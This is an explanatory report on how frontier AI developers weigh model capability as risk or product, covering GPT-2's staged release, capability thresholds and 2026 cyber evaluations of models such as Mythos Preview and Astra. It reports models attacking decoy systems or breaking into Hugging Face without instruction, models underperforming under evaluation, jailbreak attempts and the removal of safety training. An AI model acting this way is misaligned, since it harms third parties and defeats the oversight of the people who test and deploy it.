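# Whether AI Developers Should Treat Model Capability as a Risk to Manage or a Feature to Compete On

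## How AI developers came to hold back some models

Frontier AI developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide who may use each model and on what terms. They have offered most models to anyone willing to pay, and have advertised each gain in capability (what a model can do when a competent person prompts and equips it) as a reason to buy. But some of those gains also help people who want to do harm. A model that can find software flaws, for example, helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Since April 2026, several developers have therefore reserved certain capabilities, above all in cybersecurity and biology, for users they have vetted. OpenAI had set a precedent by holding back GPT-2, a text generator, for most of 2019.

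### What a frontier developer sells

Anthropic, a typical case, sells access to its Claude models through three channels, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The largest by revenue is the application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model on remote servers. API customers pay per token, a unit of text usually slightly shorter than a word. Large firms can instead sign contracts for reserved capacity, and individuals pay $20 to $200 a month for subscriptions. Claude Code, a product that programmers use to delegate coding tasks, was earning revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year by February 2026.

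More capable models raise this income by attracting customers and by taking on longer jobs. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst attributed some of the company's growth to customers deploying more agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Each step uses tokens, which Anthropic bills for.

Buyers who cannot test every model themselves look at benchmarks, standard sets of tasks used to score models, and so do investors. In June 2026 the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 9.0 out of 10 for the durability of its advantage over competitors. It cited SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 58.6%.

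Strong coding ability is hard to separate from dangerous skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a model that the company would not sell to the general public, attributes the model's ability to break into software to its general strength in coding and reasoning. The same page reports that the model had the highest scores to date on several coding tests. Anthropic could not simply remove the dangerous ability, because it came from the skills that customers pay for.

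### The range of release options

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it. How much a developer can control after release depends mostly on where those copies are. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges releases along six levels, from systems that nobody outside the company can access to systems whose every component is public. Greater openness makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control. Four positions cover most of the choices that frontier developers face.

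| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Everything, including whether the model runs at all |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has chosen | Who joins, what they may do, and whether they keep access |
| Hosted access | Any customer, through a website or API | Which requests the model answers, how much each customer uses, and who loses access |
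| Open weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Nothing, for copies that people have already downloaded |

While a model is used only internally, its developer can restrict or restore access at any time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access once it had added monitoring.

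Partner access is hard to secure. Solaiman points out that a partner can share a password or a screen without the developer noticing, and that limiting who can download a model's files is unreliable because researchers share them. A planned delay can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

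*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied the theory behind hosted release. A model file is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use without seeing how it works. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool but withholds the information. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what, through limits built into the model or through customer vetting and rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI regarded some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses case by case and could cut off customers who broke the rules.

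Developers cannot limit users to a system's harmless uses by publishing only part of it, however much they withhold. Researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code that produces text, because its output was often offensive. Shevlane observes that users either could not run it at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the full chatbot.

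Releasing a model's weights removes the remaining controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the host of a model can do and the publisher of weights cannot: monitor use, limit its volume, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. But open weights also let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and study it without the developer's permission, so Toh and Jain would still allow them for less capable systems.

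Users can sometimes get around a hosted model's restrictions with cleverly worded requests, and they can train an imitation on its answers. Hosting also leaves decisions about access with the company. Shevlane responds to this criticism by suggesting that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Hosting also lets a company charge by the token, so a company that hosts its model may not be doing so out of caution. Shevlane notes that OpenAI's reasons for hosting GPT-3 were partly commercial.

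### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, AI researchers normally published their trained models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening passage, it could often continue coherently for a page, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) opens with the model's record results on language benchmarks and the company's decision not to release it.

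OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code, and published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters. It said it feared people would use the full model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated phishing. The announcement does not call the model "too dangerous to release", though The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* and many other retellings attribute that phrase to OpenAI. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit their number at first and give the field time for discussion.

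In May the company adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one after another and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. A version with 355 million parameters came out that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. (OpenAI's first announcements gave slightly lower figures for the smaller versions.) Partners in research and security received the larger versions early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* describes the purpose of staged release as allowing time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access in future releases.

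Research during those months produced mixed evidence. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI reported in August that such results made it more cautious, but also that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. By November the argument for waiting had weakened. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility rating of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. This was limited reassurance, because only the smaller versions had been public and OpenAI conceded that it could not be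 aware of every threat.

Opinion on withholding GPT-2 had been divided from the start. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers saw a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how their releases could be misused. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, weighed both sides without reaching a verdict. He estimated that anyone could train an equivalent model in a month for about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps double that after trial and error. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore give people at least a couple of months to prepare, which he thought worthwhile. But it would also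 shut out small organisations that might build defences, while a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford to train its own model.

Clark (2024), who was OpenAI's policy director before he co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the decision in *Import AI 375*. He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later and with far better models. He thought OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings. He also suspected that holding the model back had provoked more replications than an open release would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong, though this remains a guess. His argument about cost is stronger. He estimated conservatively that a model that cost $100,000 to train in 2019 would have cost $500 five years later, so even a strict restriction could not have lasted.

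OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later presented GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected AI to advance in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had taken part in the release discussions, objected that no part of the decision rested on that expectation (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He pointed out that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and he worried that, under the new account, people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to justify caution. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that when a technology improves exponentially, people who refuse to risk acting too early will act too late. None of them points to serious harm from GPT-2 itself.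 They dispute whether an unnecessary precaution was also unreasonable, which depends on what OpenAI could have known in February 2019.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

The Decoder writes that the industry then dropped withholding in favour of testing a model, adding safeguards and releasing it. This is truer of access to models than of their weights. Solaiman found that after GPT-2 large companies increasingly closed or limited access to their most powerful language models. Developers commonly came to let any customer use a model but not download it, with Meta's Llama models as a prominent exception. Developers also learned things from wide use that laboratory tests had not shown. OpenAI reported that misuse of its API often took different forms from those it had most feared.

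In 2023, developers began to publish their own rules requiring stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of capability. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that year, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. In May 2025, Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

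On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws. It gave the model only to eleven partner organisations and about 40 others that maintain critical software. Clark's complaint about too few experiments has less force here, because Anthropic could name flaws that maintainers had since repaired, including one that was 27 years old. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, saw the public release as proof that Anthropic had manipulated the media, and compared it with GPT-2.

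By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading laboratories were asking for capability growth itself to slow down. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

Arguments about these decisions often confuse three questions. The first is whether a capability could cause serious harm if someone misused it or if the model acted badly. The second is whether restricting it reduces that harm, since rivals may offer something similar and defenders may lose access along with attackers. The third is whether a company will restrict it when competitors could take its customers. The abuses that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 were possible, but anyone could get around the restriction for $50,000 to $100,000, so it could do little to prevent them. OpenAI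 had no commercial product in 2019 and gave up almost no revenue by waiting nine months, whereas Anthropic in 2026 had billions of dollars a year at stake.

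## What it means to call a capability a risk

### Capability, hazard and risk

A capability is something a model can do when competently prompted and equipped, even if the developer forbids it or the model usually refuses. A hazard is a capability that could cause serious harm if someone misused it or if the model itself acted badly. Risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm, given who can use the capability and what safeguards are in place. A model that can break into hospital networks has a hazardous capability wherever it runs, but on a locked computer with no network connection it poses very little risk.

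Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the risk of misuse as a formula. For each kind of attack:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

AI can raise any of the three terms. The harm that a model adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Access is a further multiplier, set at 1 for a model that any API customer can use. It is lower when only vetted users have access, and it can exceed 1 for open weights because people can remove their safeguards.

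The paper applies the formula to cyberattacks, using a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Such a model would add an estimated $67.9 billion of harm a year if it were offered to any API customer. Only limiting it to internal use brought the estimate clearly below $1 billion, a reference point from California's definition of catastrophic AI risk. Limiting it to vetted users might also do so, if audits showed that identity checks and monitoring worked. The dollar amounts are weak evidence because the access multipliers were chosen without data and the benefits to defenders were not counted. But the model's abilities are the same in every scenario, and the estimate changes only because access and safeguards change.

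Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, similarly separates out the effect of safeguards. Google first assesses inherent risk, meaning the harm a model could contribute to without safeguards, and then residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once they are in place.

Risk also depends on how a model tends to behave. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could attack nearby decoy systems instead. OpenAI designed it after agents in one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra, a newer model that is much better at hacking, never did, so in this test at least, the more capable model was less inclined to misuse its capability.

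### Specific abilities, general ability and speed

People who call AI capability dangerous may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The narrowest claim is that specific capabilities are hazardous, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws or guiding a novice through the production of a known pathogen. Developers can test for these capabilities and restrict them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a capability. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also be something people could not cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to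 remedy. OpenAI tracks three areas on this basis: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

A broader claim is that general capability is hazardous. A more competent model may acquire abilities that nobody trained it for, and it can help with almost any project, including harmful ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reflects this concern in its treatment of sabotage, which covers models that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive systems and a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. No single skill makes such a model dangerous, so a developer cannot remove the danger by blocking one type of request.

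The third claim is that capabilities may grow too fast for people to manage, even if people could manage every one given enough time to repair software, build tests and write laws. Anthropic warns that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Anterola and colleagues add that fast progress would be worrying whatever caused it, because existing defences may not keep up with newer models.

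Each claim calls for a different response. Thousands of newly found software flaws are good evidence that one model's hacking ability is hazardous, but not that a better translator or tutor is. A company that lets only vetted security professionals use its best hacking model has addressed a specific hazard, but not the speed at which it builds the next one.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other available tools allow. To measure it, researchers need a comparison group. Anterola and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise in which the research institute RAND had some teams plan biological attacks with a language model and others with only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, so the models of that time gave no measurable uplift on this task.

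Uplift on one step of an attack can differ greatly from uplift on the whole. When an attacker must complete several steps in sequence, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Suppose that planning succeeds half the time and laboratory work once in a thousand attempts. The whole attack then succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, and a model that made planning perfect would raise that only to one in 1,000. Such bottlenecks reduce the concern somewhat in biology, where the later steps require materials and practical skill. They reduce it less where attackers have several ways to complete the same step, because only one has to work.

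The size of the uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021 when it assesses help with known biological and chemical threats. Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model compared with a fixed date in the past can show large uplift even when the public already has similar models.

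Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds, given the substitutes people can already obtain. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at a certain attack, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Company A then releases a model, with few safeguards, that raises the success rate to 3% and the expected harm to $300 million a year. Company B later finishes an equally capable model. Compared with a world that has no such models, B's model carries an absolute risk of $200 million a year. But the criminals already have A's model, so the marginal risk of releasing B's is almost zero.

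That conclusion holds only if criminals can get A's model and find B's no cheaper, easier or better. If A's model had strong safeguards and B's had none, B would be responsible for most of the extra $200 million. The reasoning is also circular once both models are public, because each company can justify keeping its model available by pointing to the other's. Each can then claim to add almost nothing, even though victims lose $200 million a year more than before.

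Google explicitly considers marginal risk. It considers its own release less likely to add to the danger when another public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards. Anthropic also allows this argument, but has committed to saying when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to existing risk. OpenAI reasoned similarly in November 2019, when it compared the full GPT-2 with the smaller version already in circulation.

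### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. Lawmakers have begun to build on these thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to define measurable tiers of risk.

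Although the details differ a good deal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all start from a type of severe harm and ask what abilities a model would need to cause it. They then test for those abilities, add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI tests models during development and before release, using automated evaluations and occasional deeper studies. It sets two capability levels in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI must then protect the model's weights and, in biology and cybersecurity, add safeguards against misuse before external release. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would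 be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Astra was the first model to reach Critical, OpenAI's highest risk threshold. In early August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. After gathering more evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also reported that Astra had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. OpenAI paused some of its training, continued other work under tighter security, and concluded on 1 September that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, with the most advanced cyber functions initially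 limited to a group of testers. Reaching the threshold delayed the model by some weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when the delay could end.

During that delay, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the framework to cover training as well as deployment more fully. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

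Anthropic, in the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, sets four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop novel ones
- being able to carry out sabotage in settings where people rely heavily on AI
- automating or dramatically accelerating research, with AI research as the area it tests for now

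Anthropic's staff use test results and other evidence, rather than a fixed test score, to judge whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report in which they argue how large the risk is and whether the benefits justify it. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For known chemical and biological weapons, its safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block risky requests, with exemptions for trusted users. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards and protects the model's weights against theft. For each threshold, it recommends stricter measures to the whole industry, but since February 2026 it has not promised to adopt them on its own.

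Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If marginal risk is a major part of the case for going ahead, they must also get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. It also has lower levels in some areas for significant but less than severe harm. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches one, staff develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, Google requires these steps only before external release, although it also recommends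 a level of security for the model's weights. The "appropriate governance function" then approves or rejects the release. Google does not name this body, so outsiders cannot tell who is accountable for the decision.

All three companies write their own thresholds, judge their own models against them, and can revise a threshold that has become inconvenient. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that many existing models already met a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons, which then referred to "significant help". Anthropic argued that this reading did not match the risk it was worried about, and rewrote the threshold in May. The new wording is more precise and may well be better, but a threshold only weakly constrains a company that can redefine it after its models have met it.

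### Cyber thresholds compared

The three companies differ most visibly on cybersecurity.

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do | What crossing the threshold requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Protection for the weights, and safeguards before external release or large-scale internal use |
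| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Protection for the weights, and a finding before external release that the remaining risk is acceptable |
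| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Nothing specific to cyber |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google's describe the harm that would result. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level without meeting Google's. Abilities are easier to test for, but harm is closer to what people care about. To estimate harm, Google has to make assumptions about who would attack and how well defenders would respond.

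In its earlier policy, Anthropic named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the right threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in February 2026 without setting one. Two months later, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and released it with extra safeguards and an access programme for vetted users. Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network attack but triggered no procedure in Anthropic's policy. Anterola and colleagues see this as a reason for common thresholds. But Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so in this case the company without a cyber threshold was more restrictive. A formal threshold mainly adds predictability, because outsiders know in advance when a company has promised to act and can object if it does not.

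### When the hazard is also the product

A threshold is harder to apply in cybersecurity because developers mostly cannot separate the dangerous ability from the useful ones, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice where a programmer's assumption fails and write a program that takes advantage of it. An engineer needs nearly all the same skills to confirm and repair the flaw. OpenAI defines its cybersecurity category as the ability to assist with both defence and offence.

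Developers have therefore left the skill in the model and tried to control which requests it will serve. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have caught the requests that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also warned that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work and even tasks that seem unrelated to security. The same skill is both a hazard and a selling point, and companies can separate the two only by deciding who may use it and for what.

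### Capability gained after testing

Developers assess a model before release, but its users can make it more capable afterwards. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such improvements non-model gains because they do not come from a better underlying model. Most of its authors work at Google DeepMind.

Inference gains come from using more computing power on each problem, such as by letting a model reason for longer or attempt many solutions. One such technique let a small Qwen model perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gains come from scaffolding, the tools and software that people build around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own complex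 scaffold around Claude Code. Asset gains come from resources that the developer never had, such as classified data on undisclosed flaws.

A finding that a model falls below a capability threshold applies only to the tools, time and computing power that the testers gave it. Someone with a better scaffold may get more out of the same model, and others can freely copy the scaffold's design once it is known. The developer can respond by tightening its safeguards if it hosts the model, but not if it has released the weights, so underestimating a model's capability before an open-weights release is much more serious.

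Developers try to allow for the ways a model's capabilities can grow after testing. Google tests its models with scaffolding and extra computing power, and aims to keep a safety buffer below its critical capability levels. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what an attacker with given resources could achieve in a given time, because the absolute limit of a model's ability is increasingly hard to find. They also call for monitoring after release and for oversight of the companies that build systems on top of models or run them in the cloud. The underlying model still matters, since extra computing power at the time of use did little for earlier models and became effective only after developers changed how they trained models. Testing before release therefore remains worthwhile, but its results go out of date.

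Tests can also understate what a model can already do if it performs worse under evaluation than in ordinary use. When OpenAI suspects this, its framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

### What a general index can miss

Tests for hacking or weapons skills do not measure how fast AI is improving overall. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for that speed, intended to be compatible with all three companies' thresholds for automated AI research. A developer would cross it if AI progressed at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

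The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, which can be used to measure progress across Anthropic's models. The index rose from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 357 days, which gives a baseline of 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161. One comparison uses Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145, because the more recent Opus 4.6 had come out less than three months before Mythos Preview. A second comparison uses Opus 4.6, which scored 152.

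| Comparison | Points gained | Days | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

On either comparison, Mythos Preview falls well short of five. The scores are approximate because they were read from Anthropic's published document, and Anthropic chose the benchmarks.

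The figure of five comes from OpenAI, whose Critical level for self-improvement means progress in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the normal rate. Anterola and colleagues reconcile the two by counting the extra progress. Five times the normal rate for a quarter of a year yields one additional year's worth of progress, and so does twice the normal rate for a full year. Measured this way, Mythos Preview looks closer to the line. It gained about 10 points more in 134 days than the old trend would predict, and a year's worth is about 16. At the same pace, the surplus would reach 16 points in roughly seven months. Even that surplus would not meet the proposed threshold, because a company that improved steadily at four times the old rate would never reach five.

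A single score can also hide a sudden change in one field. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models went from never completing a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network to completing it in six of ten attempts. The index blends this change with results from many other tests. Anterola and colleagues designed their growth threshold for automated research and propose a separate one for cyber, which any full completion of the simulated attack would trigger. The growth rate of 2.66 is therefore no reassurance about Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and the jump in hacking doesn't prove that AI progress in general sped up as much.

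### Whether only use needs managing

Someone could reject thresholds altogether because capability is neutral. The ability to find software flaws harms nobody until someone uses it to attack, and it also lets maintainers fix those flaws first. On this view, governments should punish attacks and regulate particular uses, and developers should be free to make their models as capable as they can. The argument has some force, because limiting an ability affects many harmless users along with a few dangerous ones. Google partly accepts the argument and recommends against the heaviest security for models with strong hacking skills, because defenders could automate their work too and stricter measures would slow innovation.

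People can manage how a model is used only if they can see the use and stop it in time. The developer of a hosted model can often do both, but not once someone has downloaded or stolen the weights. Punishment afterwards is also a poor remedy for harm that is immediate or irreversible, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen.

The argument also assumes that a human user makes the harmful choice. But GPT-5.6 Sol attacked decoy systems without being told to. Rules about customers' conduct do not cover unauthorised action by the model, which OpenAI treats as a separate path to harm that exists during internal development as well as after release.

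The case for managing only how a model is used is strongest when the developer hosts the model and can observe requests and withdraw access, and when people could repair the harm from the worst likely misuse. It is weakest when a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could cause severe harm.

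## How dangerous the cyber and biology capabilities of 2026 models are

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public mainly because of its cyber capabilities. The model's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied it in April, states that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. By December, two OpenAI models had completed a much harder test than any Mythos Preview had passed, and a Chinese developer had published the weights of a model that matched Mythos Preview's successor on three tests. The evidence that models could help someone make a biological weapon is much weaker.

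Most of this evidence comes from controlled tests, in which testers often remove the model's safeguards and use a simplified target. These tests measure the potential for harm, so security agencies' reports of real attacks are a better guide to the harm people will actually suffer.

### Turning flaws into working attacks

To use a software flaw, an attacker has to find it, trigger it, and write an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. The exploit makes the flaw dangerous, because triggering a flaw does not necessarily give the attacker any control.

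Anthropic first assessed Mythos Preview by asking it to search real software for unknown flaws and write exploits for them. The model found the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic announced in April, but the test was a poor way to compare models because nobody knew how many flaws there were to find. Anthropic also reported a score of 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark of reproducing known flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best earlier model, could already do most of the benchmark, with a score of 66.6%.

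The models differed far more in writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, gives results on three benchmarks hard enough to show differences between the newest models.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 already repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and several other browsers that runs code from web pages. They gave each model a vulnerable version of V8 and the repair, and asked for an exploit. A program then checked how much control the exploit gained. At the highest level, an attacker could run any code within V8, which in a browser is like taking over a whole tab. Every model could trigger the flaws, but in the standard set-up only Mythos Preview reached the highest level, for 21 of the 41. One other model reached it for two flaws when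 run with its developer's own scaffold.

One of those exploits surprised Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark. Publicly known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee and another specialist had once discussed the approach it used and dismissed it as too complex.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other institutions developed ExploitGym, which covers 898 repaired flaws in widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system. Each model had two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if successes through a flaw other than the intended one also count.

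The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, measures how much models can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. It used 12 contracts that people had attacked in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation and took the equivalent of $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. With so few contracts, one or two valuable ones could account for much of that lead.

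These benchmarks leave out much of a real attack. ExploitBench and ExploitGym gave the model information about the flaw, so it did not have to find the flaw itself. The main ExploitGym runs also left some standard defences switched off, and Mythos Preview still failed about three-quarters of the tasks, even by the more generous count. Anthropic ran its own models in these tests, although ExploitBench's creators verified the results. These limits do not explain the jump from 15 successes to 157 between two models released a few months apart, because both models faced the same conditions.

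### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, provided the main independent check on Anthropic's claims. It has tested frontier models' hacking skills since 2023, before Anthropic was promoting Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's commentary *That Mythos moment* points out that the Institute could therefore compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on the same tests.

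The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to link many steps together. The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company's network, takes 32 steps from first exploration to full control, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Anterola and colleagues used the result from a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the Institute tested later and which finished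 the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but the Institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In The Last Ones, the model started with network access and was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test also had no staff watching for intruders and few of the defensive tools that companies often use.

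The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, rates each task by how long a human expert would take, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, the Institute estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the Institute had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

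How far the newest models are above the trend is uncertain because the Institute had run out of hard tasks. It had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. The Institute had also timed few humans on the tasks, so the durations are mostly expert guesses. It also limited how much computing each model could use, so the results understate what the newest models can do. The direction of the trend is clear, but any precise doubling time projected from these data is based on very few tasks and models.

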